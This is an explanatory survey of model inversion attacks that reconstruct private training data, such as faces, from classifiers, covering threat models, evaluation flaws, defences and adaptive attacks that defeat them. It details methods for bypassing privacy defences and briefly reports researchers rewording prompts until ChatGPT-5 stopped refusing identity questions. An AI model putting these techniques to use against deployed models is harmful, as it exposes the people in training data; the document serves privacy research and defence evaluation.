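# Realistic threat models for model inversion attacks

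## What is a model inversion attack, and what must a threat model for one state?

A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct private data from a trained machine-learning model, or from something it produces. The private data are usually training records, such as photographs of faces, medical files or survey answers. The attacker lacks these records but has the model, or can send it queries, and may also make prior assumptions about the people behind the data. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, and what counts as success. Without one, a report that researchers "recovered faces from a neural network" is hard to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the researchers had full access to the network's internals or only a person's name and a way to send queries.

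### How a classifier comes to carry information about its training data

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the names of forty employees. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The function computes the scores using weights, which are adjustable numbers that can run to many millions. In training, the developer runs labelled photographs through the function and changes the weights a little at a time so that the right name gets a higher score. The trained classifier works without the photographs. The developer may publish the weights, or keep them and sell access to a query interface, and may believe in either case that the photographs stay private.

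The model's weights are learned from the employees' photographs. To distinguish one employee from the other thirty-nine, the weights have to encode something about how that employee looks. The scores depend on the weights, so someone who submits many images and tracks how the score for one name changes can work out which features raise it.

That leak concerns a class as a whole, but models can also memorise single records. Wen, Liu and colleagues' review, *SoK* (2025; short for "systematisation of knowledge"), uses a standard measure of memorisation, defined as the chance that a model labels a record correctly when the record was in its training data, minus the chance when it was not. If a classifier labels an oddly lit photograph correctly 95% of the time when it trained on that photograph and 40% of the time otherwise, the memorisation of that photograph is 0.55. NIST (2025), the US standards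 institute, says memorisation partly explains why attackers can reconstruct training samples.

### Warfarin doses and forty faces

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of medical dosing. The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers had published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, other medicines and genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could run such a formula backwards to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

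They fitted a linear model to the records of 2,644 patients. They assumed the attacker could query the model and knew the target patient's stable dose, age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knew how common each value of each attribute was in the data and how large the model's errors tended to be. In a stronger version, the attacker knew everything about the patient except the genes. To infer a missing gene, the attacker runs the patient's record through the model with each possible variant filled in, then weights each variant by how well the predicted dose fits the real one and by how common the values are. The attacker guesses the variant with the greatest weight.

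Someone who always guesses the most common VKORC1 variant is right for 36% of patients. The attack did up to 22 percentage points better, and came within about 5 points of a model built specifically to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, where always guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, the attack gained essentially nothing. Its guesses about VKORC1 were only 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. What the results show about privacy is still in dispute.

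That method works only when the attacker can list every candidate, such as the handful of variants of a gene. Nobody can list all possible photographs, so in 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the list with a search. They trained three face classifiers on a public database of 40 people, using seven black-and-white photographs of each. The simplest was softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, and the other two were small neural networks. The attacker knew one label, a person's name, and had no picture of anyone.

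The search starts from a blank image of about 10,000 pixels. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would alter the score for the chosen name. It then adjusts the pixels to raise that score. It stops after 5,000 steps, or sooner if the image stops improving. On average, the search took 1.4 seconds with softmax regression and roughly 12 and 21 minutes with the two neural networks.

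The researchers tested the reconstructions by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match each one to one of five photographs or to answer that the person was not among them. Workers were right 75% of the time for softmax regression, compared with a little under 20% for random guessing. The images from the two neural networks were blurrier or fainter, and workers matched them less accurately. The attack therefore worked less well on the two models that were better classifiers and more similar to modern ones.

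### Four goals under one name

The warfarin attacker already knew a lot about a particular patient and wanted to infer one missing sensitive attribute. The 2015 paper also includes an attack of this kind, on decision trees that users of an online service had built from survey answers. The attacker knew most of a respondent's answers and tried to infer another, such as whether the respondent had ever cheated on a partner.

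The face attack produces a class representative, an image that shows what a class looks like without copying any one photograph. This may be enough to identify somebody when each class is one person, but a representative of a class such as "pneumonia" or "truck" need not reveal anything about an individual. NIST holds that model inversion in this sense yields images similar in meaning to the training images and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Wen and colleagues report that some researchers discount it as a form of data reconstruction for the same reason.

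Recovering a particular training record is harder, and the known methods rely on strong assumptions. One attack that Wen and colleagues review recovers training examples from the weights of a two-class network, but its theory requires a specific type of network and an idealised form of training. Another requires the attacker to already have every training record except the one to be reconstructed.

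An attacker may also want to recover an input that someone gave the model at use time, in which case the victim need not appear in the training data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies this attack on text. Many systems store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text internally. The attacker obtains an embedding and tries to recover the words. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) studies a similar case for images, in which a user's device runs the first part of a network and sends the intermediate result to a server, which may try to reconstruct the image.

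Surveys disagree about which of these to call model inversion. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to the recovery of attributes, representatives, samples and use-time inputs. It excludes gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from the updates that participants share in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes gradient inversion. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025) equates model inversion with the reconstruction of training samples and lists attribute inference separately, which would exclude the attack for which Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the term. By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, classes attribute inference as "partial inversion". A success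 rate for "model inversion" therefore means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal.

Two related attacks are easier to distinguish from model inversion. In membership inference, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In the extraction of memorised text, the attacker gets a generative model to output passages of its training data instead of reconstructing them from scores or weights. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group both with model inversion as attacks that use a model to obtain information about its training data.

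### The general form of the attack

Most recent attacks on image classifiers set up the same optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the *w* that makes this sum as small as possible:

−log P(*y* | G(*w*)) + λ R(*w*)

Here *y* is the class under attack, for instance one person's name. G is a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers *w*, called the latent vector, into a picture. The attacker trains the generator on public images or downloads one ready-made, so that almost any *w* gives a plausible face. P(*y* | G(*w*)) is the target model's confidence that the picture G(*w*) belongs to class *y*. The negative logarithm of this confidence is small when the confidence is high (about 0.1 at 0.9) and large when it is low (about 4.6 at 0.01). R(*w*) is the prior term, a penalty on pictures that look unlikely, computed without the target model. The number λ sets the weight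 of that penalty relative to the confidence term.

An attacker who has the target model's weights starts from a random *w*, generates the picture and runs it through the model. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through both networks to find which small change in *w* would lower it, makes that change, and repeats.

Adding these two terms follows from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a candidate given the class is proportional to the probability of the class given the candidate, times the candidate's prior probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, with λ equal to 1 and R equal to the negative log of the prior probability. The warfarin attack did the same calculation over a short list of values, multiplying each value's fit to the dose by how common the value was. The 2015 face attack used no generator and no prior term. It adjusted pixels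 directly to minimise one minus the score, which, like the logarithmic cost, falls as the score rises.

On deep networks the pixel search tends to fail because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, it drifts towards images that score highly for the target class but show nothing recognizable. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia judged that convincing inversions had until then come only from simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and presented GMI, the attack that introduced the generator. GMI's prior term uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and gives a lower penalty to images the discriminator rates as more realistic. Several later attacks changed the prior term but, as *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself* (2025) notes, kept the same kind of classification loss.

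*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains geometrically why the generator helps. By the chain rule, each component of the gradient for *w* measures how the loss changes along one direction in which the generator can vary its picture. Pixel changes that would only add static mostly drop out of the gradient because the generator cannot produce them. The same mechanism raises the question of how much of the final face came from the target model rather than the generator.

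When the goal is to recover an input supplied at use time, the attacker looks for an input that matches an observation rather than a class. The first term then becomes the distance between the embedding or intermediate result the attacker observed and the one a candidate input would produce. An attacker with enough auxiliary data (data already in hand, usually public and similar to the private data) can skip this search by running those data through the model and training a second network to map the outputs back to the inputs.

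### The six entries of a threat model

A usable threat model for any of these attacks has six entries: the goal, whose data are at stake, the attacker's access to the model, the attacker's prior knowledge, the attacker's resources and the test of success. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, draw on cryptography and arrive at much the same list. They write each privacy attack as a game, which requires them to state these choices explicitly. In the game, a challenger trains a model, gives the adversary whatever the rules allow, and checks the adversary's guess.

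The goal is one of the four above. Whose data are at stake matters because some people are more exposed than others. The game measures the average risk if the challenger picks the victim at random, and the worst case if the adversary picks. Salem and colleagues warn that outliers can face a much higher risk than the average.

There are three main levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only output scores, and with label-only access, only the predicted label. An attacker with less access generally needs more queries or more guesswork. Some cases fall between these levels, such as an attacker who knows which public model the developer started from. Definitions of these terms also vary. Salem and colleagues treat label-only access as black-box access, and NIST's definition of a white-box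 attacker includes knowledge of the training data, which is what a model inversion attack tries to uncover.

Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows or has before the attack. Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers with no data, attackers with data from a similar distribution (for example, because they know the training set contains human faces), and attackers who can draw from the same distribution (their example is an attacker with images of a specific person). The last two differ greatly, and a phrase like "auxiliary data" can hide the difference.

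An attacker's resources are queries, computing power and time. Most formal definitions do not limit them, according to Salem and colleagues, although a real service can count a client's queries and cut the client off.

The success test needs a baseline, which is how often the attacker would be right without the model. Salem and colleagues use advantage, (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *p* is the attacker's success rate and *g* is the baseline. An advantage of 0 means the model didn't help the attacker, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

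Even with a baseline, the choice of measure can determine whether an attack counts as a success. In the infidelity survey, always guessing "no" would have been right for about 82.9% of respondents, and the white-box attack was right for about 86.4%, an advantage of only 0.2. Yet the attack found about a fifth of the respondents who had answered yes, and everyone it marked as a "yes" had given that answer. On a second survey, which asked about watching pornography, the attack was slightly less accurate than always guessing "no", so by accuracy it was worthless. But it still exposed a few of the people who had answered yes, fewer than one in a hundred, and again marked nobody as a "yes" wrongly.

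For the 2015 face attack, the six entries read as follows.

| Entry | The face attack of Fredrikson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Goal | A class representative: an image good enough for someone to pick the person out of a set of faces |
| Whose data | Any of the 40 people in the training set; the researchers attacked all of them |
| Access | White-box in the main experiments; exact confidence scores in a black-box variant |
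| Prior knowledge | The person's name or label; no photographs and no auxiliary data |
| Resources | One eight-core computer; from 1.4 seconds to about 21 minutes per face; no limit on queries |
| Success test | Mechanical Turk workers match the image to one of five photographs or answer "not present"; random guessing scores just under 20% |

The paper's introduction describes an attacker with only a name and query access to a face recognition service. The black-box version of the attack was practical against softmax regression, taking about a minute per face, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days to recover a single face from either of the neural networks.

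## What do the standard laboratory experiments assume?

Most recent experiments assume that the attacker has the target model's weights, a ready-made face generator and unlimited time, and that the private data are photographs of celebrities. Many of them use the attack introduced in *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022). *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) calls it the primary attack for testing defences on high-resolution images, and uses it with the same datasets, generator and type of evaluation model as the 2022 paper.

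### One attack from start to finish

The researchers first train the model they will attack. Struppek and colleagues used two collections of celebrity photographs. FaceScrub is a public list of links to 106,863 photographs of 530 people. They obtained 37,878 of these and trained on 34,090, about 64 per person. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. They took the 1,000 people with the most photographs, cropped and aligned the faces, and trained on about 27 photographs per person. The classifiers named the right person in about 95% of unseen FaceScrub photographs and 86% of unseen CelebA ones. The researchers then attack the model without using the photographs.

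The attacker downloads StyleGAN2, a generator that other researchers trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-resolution portraits from the photo site Flickr. The same generator works against any face classifier without retraining. Its pictures include hair, clothing and background, which the private photographs mostly lack, so the attacker crops each picture to the centre, then shrinks it to the size the classifier expects.

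To find good starting points, the attacker draws 2,000 random latent vectors (5,000 for CelebA), turns each into a face, and runs the face and its mirror image through the target model. For each person under attack, the attacker keeps the 200 vectors whose faces score highest.

The attacker then improves each of the 200 vectors with about 50 steps of the usual gradient search, randomly cropping each face slightly before the target model scores it. Struppek and colleagues left the general form's prior term out of the loss because it would keep the pictures close to the public portraits and away from the private photographs. When they added a discriminator penalty back, attack accuracy against one FaceScrub model fell from 94% to 79%.

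They also replaced −log P, where P is the target model's confidence in the chosen person. The gradient of −log P with respect to that person's raw score is P − 1. At a confidence of 0.99 the gradient is only −0.01, so the picture almost stops changing, even if most of the face is left over from the random starting point. The replacement is a distance from hyperbolic geometry:

d(*u*, *v*) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖*u* − *v*‖² / ((1 − ‖*u*‖²)(1 − ‖*v*‖²)) )

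Here *u* is the list of the model's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The target *v* has 0.9999 in the chosen person's position and 0 everywhere else, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. As *u* approaches *v*, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so small differences still count as large distances and the gradient stays useful. When −log P was used instead of this distance, accuracy fell from 94% to 76%.

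Nearly all the finished pictures get a score close to 1 from the target model, including some that look nothing like the person, and the attacker has no photograph to check them against. The attacker therefore takes 100 random crops of each picture, averages their scores, and keeps the 50 pictures with the highest averages. A face with the right features should keep its score when part of it is missing. Struppek and colleagues show three failed reconstructions that scored close to 1 when whole and nearly 0 after cropping. Without this filter, accuracy was 80%.

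To score the attack, the researchers train an evaluation model, a second classifier of a different design, on the same private photographs. Attack accuracy is the share of the final pictures that the evaluation model assigns to the right person. It was 93% to 95% for three FaceScrub models and 73% to 83% for three CelebA models, while picking a name at random would be right at most 0.2% of the time. The evaluation model's reliability is disputed.

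### Earlier attacks took both sets of photographs from one source

GMI, the first attack to use a generator, had an easier task in one respect, because its generator was trained on photographs from the same collection as the target model's. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues split CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in two. They trained the target model on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people and the generator on photographs of other people, so the generator could not simply have learned a victim's face. But they cropped all the photographs in the same way and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, so the generator produced faces with the same framing and resolution as the private ones. GMI's attack accuracy ranged from 28% to 46%, depending on the target model.

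In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) kept this split and improved the attack. Later papers call their version KEDMI. They labelled the public photographs with the target model's scores and trained the generator with those labels, so that it would learn the features the target model relies on. They also searched for a range of latent vectors for each person instead of a single one. Against VGG16, an older image classifier, KEDMI reached 72% accuracy, compared with 21% for GMI.

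They then tested how much the shared source mattered by training the generator on other datasets. KEDMI's accuracy fell from 72% to 36% with FFHQ and to 13% with FaceScrub, whose pictures were often small, badly lit or showed only part of a face. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) repeated the FFHQ comparison but measured accuracy with a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text). Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 70% to 38%.

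Struppek and colleagues designed their attack to cope with this mismatch. When they gave every attack a generator trained on FFHQ and targeted a FaceScrub classifier, GMI scored 13%, KEDMI 6% and their own attack 88%. Part of the gap may come from the older generators, which were designed for 64-pixel images and had to be enlarged for the test. Their attack still depends on a suitable generator, and with one trained on 1,336 faces from paintings and other artworks, its accuracy fell from 94% to 75% on a FaceScrub model and from 83% to 37% on a CelebA model.

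### Which assumptions help the attacker?

The table compares the standard experiment with systems that people might actually deploy.

| Assumption in the experiment | How a deployed system may differ | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, aligned faces | Faces may be small, turned away or half hidden | Helps, unless the system also crops and aligns faces before training |
| One class per person | A class may cover thousands of people, as "pneumonia" does | Helps: the class representative is a portrait of one person |
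| Many photos per person | The developer may have only one or two of each person | Probably helps |
| A fixed list of people | Many face recognition systems compare embeddings, so they can add people without retraining | Helps: without a list there is no class score to raise |
| Known class labels | The outputs may be bare numbers | Helps a little: without names, the attacker gets a face but must work out whose it is |
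| Weights in hand | The owner may keep the weights on a server | Helps, but makes no difference if the owner publishes the weights or ships them on a device |
| A matching generator | Face generators are free to download, but rarer kinds of image may have none | Helps, most of all outside faces |
| No time limit | A service can limit queries | Helps against a service; makes no difference to someone who has the weights |
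| Fixed attack settings | A real attacker can tune the attack to the model | Hinders |

The number of photographs per person varies widely between datasets. CelebA averages about 20, or 30 among its 1,000 most photographed people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, another public dataset that Yang and colleagues list, has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, of whom only 1,680 have more than one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that GMI generally worked better on models trained with more images per class. A classifier trained on one or two photographs of each person might therefore reveal less about what most of them look like. It could still memorise individual photographs, but attack accuracy does not measure this memorisation.

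The assumption of a fixed list of people doesn't match how some systems work. Struppek and colleagues illustrate the danger with the leaked model of a phone that unlocks by face recognition. But such a phone typically checks whether a face matches its owner's stored embedding. It doesn't have a separate output for each of several hundred people, so their attack would need a different objective.

An attacker could plausibly get access to the weights. Struppek and colleagues point to hacks, leaks and dishonest cloud providers, and Chen and colleagues to online collections where anyone can download whole models. With the weights, the attack takes little time. It runs the target model about 30,000 times per person, 10,000 in the search and 20,000 in the filtering. Struppek and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 candidate pictures, and at that rate an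 attacker could work through all 530 people in FaceScrub in under two days.

The attacker also needs to know roughly what the private photographs look like. When Struppek and colleagues shrank the generated faces to 168 pixels instead of the 224 used in training, accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. They argue that an attacker without this knowledge could try several sizes and compare the results.

### Why researchers test against a strong attacker

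If an attack recovers a recognisable face that the attacker could not have produced without the model, the model held information about that person, even if the experimental conditions favoured the attacker. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may hold little information or the attack may be weak.

A failed attack can be misleading, as tests on VGG16 networks trained on 1,000 CelebA identities show. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, the pixel search from 2015 scored 0% and GMI scored 28%. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GMI scored 21% and KEDMI scored 72%. The attacks improved while the type of network and the source of the data stayed the same. Chen and colleagues concluded that the earlier results were poor because the attacks were badly designed, not because deep networks memorise little about private data.

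Smith and colleagues found the same problem in tests of defences. Researchers often run Plug and Play Attacks with the published settings, even when a defence works by disrupting the gradients that the attack follows. Smith and colleagues changed the loss and multiplied the learning rate, which controls the step size, by ten. Attack accuracy rose from 82% to 97% against an undefended FaceScrub model, and from 11% to 69% against NegLS, a defence that makes the model overconfident. A separate face recognition network also placed the new reconstructions closer to the private photographs, so the evidence for the gain does not come only from the usual evaluation model. The developers of NegLS had tried a different loss and a higher learning rate, but had not combined them.

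Smith and colleagues therefore treat measured leakage as a lower bound on what a model exposes, if the judge is right. Formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the trained model, assume an even stronger attacker. But the lower bound applies only to the model the researchers attacked. A high score on a celebrity classifier does not establish a minimum leakage for a hospital's scan classifier or a face recognition system trained on two photographs per person.

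### The call for more realistic tests

Yang and colleagues argue that researchers test most threat models in controlled laboratory conditions, while real deployments have noisy data, varied datasets and fast-changing architectures, all of which can affect how well an attack works. They call for attacks that exploit newer architectures such as transformers (the design behind today's language models), tests on noisier and more varied data than CelebA, and defences that keep models useful as threats change.

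The standard experiments cover a narrow range of data and models. Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 standard set-ups, and the private data in all of them came from the face datasets FaceScrub and CelebA or a collection of dog photographs. All but one of the target models were convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. In 2026, Smith and colleagues still attacked two convolutional designs from 2015 and 2017.

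Yang and colleagues do not measure how much noise weakens an attack, or say what a realistic attacker would know and be able to access. The usual data already contain some noise. Struppek and colleagues say that a significant share of FaceScrub's pictures are mislabelled or low in resolution, and their attack still scored above 90% on most of the models they trained on it. This is only weak evidence that attacks work on noisy data, because the classifiers agreed with the labels on about 95% of unseen photographs, so probably no more than about one label in twenty was wrong.

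A realistic attacker is not always weaker than the one in the standard experiments. An attacker who can only query a commercial service has no access to the gradients, but one who steals the weights can tune the attack for weeks, which few published tests attempt. Researchers could address much of the criticism by still giving the attacker the weights and a good generator, but training the target model on badly lit, mislabelled photographs, with many pictures of some people and few of others. If the attack failed, they would still have to adapt it to that model before concluding that the messy data protected anyone.

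## Do published success rates overstate or understate what leaks?

Published success rates can both overstate and understate what leaks. They overstate what the standard attack recovers because many of the reconstructions that researchers count as successes do not look like the person under attack. Ho and colleagues found this by testing the same attacks with a different evaluator. The rates can also understate what a better attack would recover, because the standard attack is weaker than it could be, especially against models with a defence. Smith and colleagues showed this weakness by changing the loss and the learning rate.

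### Why the usual judge accepts wrong faces

Almost all recent studies judge attacks with an evaluation model, which is meant to "imitate a human evaluator" (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023, *Be Careful What You Smooth For*). But the evaluation model learns from the same private photographs as the target model and chooses among the same names. Ho and colleagues argue that pictures that fool one will therefore tend to fool the other.

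Their argument rests on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has built to make a classifier err. In the better-known kind, Type II, the change to a photograph is too slight for a person to notice, but the classifier changes its answer. In a Type I example, the picture changes so much that anyone would see the difference, but the classifier's answer stays the same. If *f* is the classifier, *h* is an ideal observer, *x* is the original photograph and *x*′ is the altered picture, then a Type I example satisfies

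*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), but *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*)

A reconstruction can be a false positive, a picture that the model accepts as the target although it shows somebody else. Model inversion and adversarial attacks both adjust an input to raise a fixed model's score for one label. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool other networks that learned the same task from similar data. The evaluation model is such a network, so it may accept the same false positives.

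The match between the two definitions doesn't show why the evaluation model errs, so Ho and colleagues ran a control. They collected reconstructions that did not look like their targets and an equal number of real portraits of strangers. They then labeled each portrait with a randomly chosen name from FaceScrub. The evaluation model accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the target, but only 0.94% of the strangers' portraits as the person named in the label. With a different network as the evaluation model, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

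So the failed reconstructions have something that random faces lack, though it need not be an adversarial pattern. A failed reconstruction may have the target's hair, skin tone or jaw and still look like a different person, and a classifier choosing among 530 names could pick the right one from that partial likeness. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control than photographs of random strangers. The difference matters for privacy because a partial likeness, unlike an adversarial pattern, reveals something about the target that a person could see.

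### A vision-language model as judge

Ho and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0, a vision-language model from Google, to judge the reconstructions because it had not been through the target model's kind of training. They showed Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether it showed the same person, allowing for age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. They counted the reconstruction as a success if Gemini answered yes.

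Ho and colleagues tested Gemini on pairs of real photographs before relying on it. On FaceScrub, Gemini correctly identified 93.84% of matching pairs as the same person and wrongly identified 4.41% of non-matching pairs as the same person. On CelebA, the rates were 94.88% and 8.25%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer nearly four in five questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity. It then did about as well as Gemini.

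One of the 27 set-ups shows how far the judges can differ. The target model was ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on FaceScrub, and the attack was the Plug & Play attack with the usual portrait generator. The evaluation model accepted 91.39% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.37%. Taking Gemini's answers as the truth, the evaluation model accepted 94.58% of the pictures that looked like the target (its true-positive rate) and 90.09% of those that did not (its false-positive rate). Its overall score is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each kind of picture is:

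0.2837 × 0.9458 + 0.7163 × 0.9009 = 0.2683 + 0.6453 = 0.9136

This figure, 91.36%, is within 0.03 percentage points of the reported 91.39%. Only 26.83 points of it come from pictures that look like the target, so about 29% of the reported successes are real.

The evaluation model accepted most pictures and was hardly more likely to accept a good likeness than a bad one, so its result for any single picture is almost worthless. Its overall acceptance rate can still match Gemini's by chance. When KEDMI attacked a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, the evaluation model accepted 73.13% of the pictures and Gemini accepted 69.53%. But the evaluation model accepted 74.59% of the pictures Gemini accepted and 69.80% of those Gemini rejected, so the two agreed on only about 61% of the pictures. Random acceptance at the same two rates would produce about 59% agreement.

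Gemini accepted fewer than 80% of the reconstructions in all 27 set-ups, although several attacks had scored above 90% with the evaluation model. The gap also appears outside face recognition. On a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, the evaluation model accepted 66% of reconstructions and Gemini accepted 45%.

### How far to trust the new judge

Gemini also makes mistakes, and it makes more on reconstructions than on real photographs. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people accepted as likenesses and 22.88% of those that people rejected. These percentages fit a split of 62 accepted and 153 rejected, which would mean that people accepted 29% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 44%.

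Gemini's 28.37% may therefore still be too high. If a judge accepts a share *a* of good likenesses and a share *b* of bad ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, then the true share of good likenesses is

(*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Correcting for Gemini's errors lowers the figure for the ResNet-18 set-up to about 27% using its error rates on real FaceScrub photographs, or about 8% using its error rates on the reconstructions that people judged. The 8% figure is shaky because those error rates come from a small sample that mixes five attacks and leaves out the pictures that people disagreed about. The error rates also clearly vary between set-ups. In one, where the generator had learned from artworks, Gemini accepted fewer than 2% of the pictures, so it can't have wrongly accepted 23% of the bad ones, as it did in the sample.

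In a separate comparison with human judgements, Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of bad likenesses and the evaluation model 43.70%, which confirms that Gemini is the better judge. However, the evaluation model's error rate was much lower here than in the ResNet-18 set-up, where it was 90.09%.

All these figures count pictures, but a privacy officer would want to know how many people are exposed. The attack produces dozens of pictures per person. If 28% of the pictures are good and those are spread evenly across people, nearly everyone in the training set has at least one recognisable portrait. If the good pictures are concentrated on a few people, the attack may expose fewer than a third of the training set. The attacker also has to work out which pictures are good without the four real photographs that Gemini had.

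### Defences that mislead the attack

The evaluation model's errors inflate published success rates. A weak attack can lower them, and this effect is largest for models with a defence. Six defences recur in this research, and each changes how the developer trains the model.

MID (Mutual Information Defense) penalises the network for carrying information about the input photograph into its internal features. BiDO (Bilateral Dependency Optimization) applies a similar penalty and also rewards features that depend strongly on the label. TL-DMI starts from a network pretrained on public images, freezes its early layers, and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. MIDRE blanks out random patches of the training photographs, so the network trains on fewer complete faces.

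For each name, Trap-MID plants a trapdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model return that name whatever else is in the picture. The attacker's search then tends to find the pattern instead of the face.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting introduced NegLS, a defence that changes the target outputs used in training. Normally the developer trains a classifier to output 1 for the right name and 0 for the others. NegLS sets the first target above 1 and the others below 0, for example (1.2, −0.1, −0.1) with three classes. No probability can reach these values, so training keeps pushing the model towards extreme confidence. In an illustration using points on a plane, a simple attack took 763 steps to reach 95% confidence against an ordinary model and 53 against a NegLS model. The attack on the NegLS model stopped far from the training data, because the model was confident almost everywhere. On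 FaceScrub, NegLS cut Plug & Play's attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the model's own accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found the same overconfidence in BiDO and MIDRE. They measured each model's average confidence in its top answer on photographs of people outside its training set. The average was 0.42 for an undefended model, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for NegLS. The attack starts from such faces, so it reaches high confidence early against these defences. The gradient then shrinks, and the image stops improving while it is still far from the target.

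They tested this explanation by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing any predicted label. As they raised the constant for the defended models, attack accuracy climbed from 29% to 84%. When they rescaled an undefended model's scores to raise its confidence, attack accuracy fell from 90% to 56%. Neither change altered what the models had learned. Anyone who holds the weights can rescale the scores in the same way, so an attacker who thinks to do this can remove much of the protection.

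Overconfidence is also a problem for the system's ordinary users. If the operator of the NegLS model set a threshold that let in 95% of the people it was trained to recognize, the same threshold would let in about 98% of strangers.

### What changes when the attack adapts

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the model or defence. Smith and colleagues kept the generator and target models fixed, raised the learning rate, and replaced the Plug & Play attack's hyperbolic distance with one of two losses. The first was the ordinary −log P, where P is the confidence in the chosen person. The second applied the idea behind NegLS to the attack.

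The gradient of −log P, which is P − 1, vanishes as P approaches 1. With negative smoothing of strength 0.05, the gradient becomes roughly P − 1.05, which is −0.05 at full confidence. This nonzero gradient lets the attack continue where an overconfident model would otherwise stall it.

Smith and colleagues also scored the pictures with a second judge, which the table calls the robust judge. It has the same design as the usual evaluation model, but they trained it on photographs altered to fool it (adversarial training), so it relies less on patterns that people can't see. It names the right person in 93.3% of unseen FaceScrub photographs, compared with 96.9% for the usual judge. All the scores are for ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trained on FaceScrub. "Best attack" means the highest score among the standard attack and the two adaptive ones.

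| Model under attack | Standard attack, usual judge | Best attack, usual judge | Standard attack, robust judge | Best attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 55.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
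| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training (stronger version) | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 96.0% |

Trap-MID's score under the best attack is higher than the undefended model's score under the standard attack. A developer who compared the two models only under the standard attack, where Trap-MID scored 40.1% and the undefended model 82.3%, would have concluded that the trapdoor halved the leakage.

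Trap-MID tests its defence against adaptive attackers who know about the trapdoors, and MIDRE tests against ones who know which parts of the images are being erased. Smith and colleagues changed two ordinary settings together and did more damage than these elaborate attacks.

Their changes do not work everywhere. On CelebA, the score against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The researchers also tried the changes on IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's internal features as well as its latent vector. The score against NegLS rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, but most other scores fell, including the one for the undefended model. Even within the Plug & Play attack, the wrong loss can lower the score. Against BiDO, one adaptive version reached 87.6%, but the other reached only 57.5%, less than the standard attack. Researchers can report the best of the three because they have the private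 photographs, but an attacker would have to choose without them.

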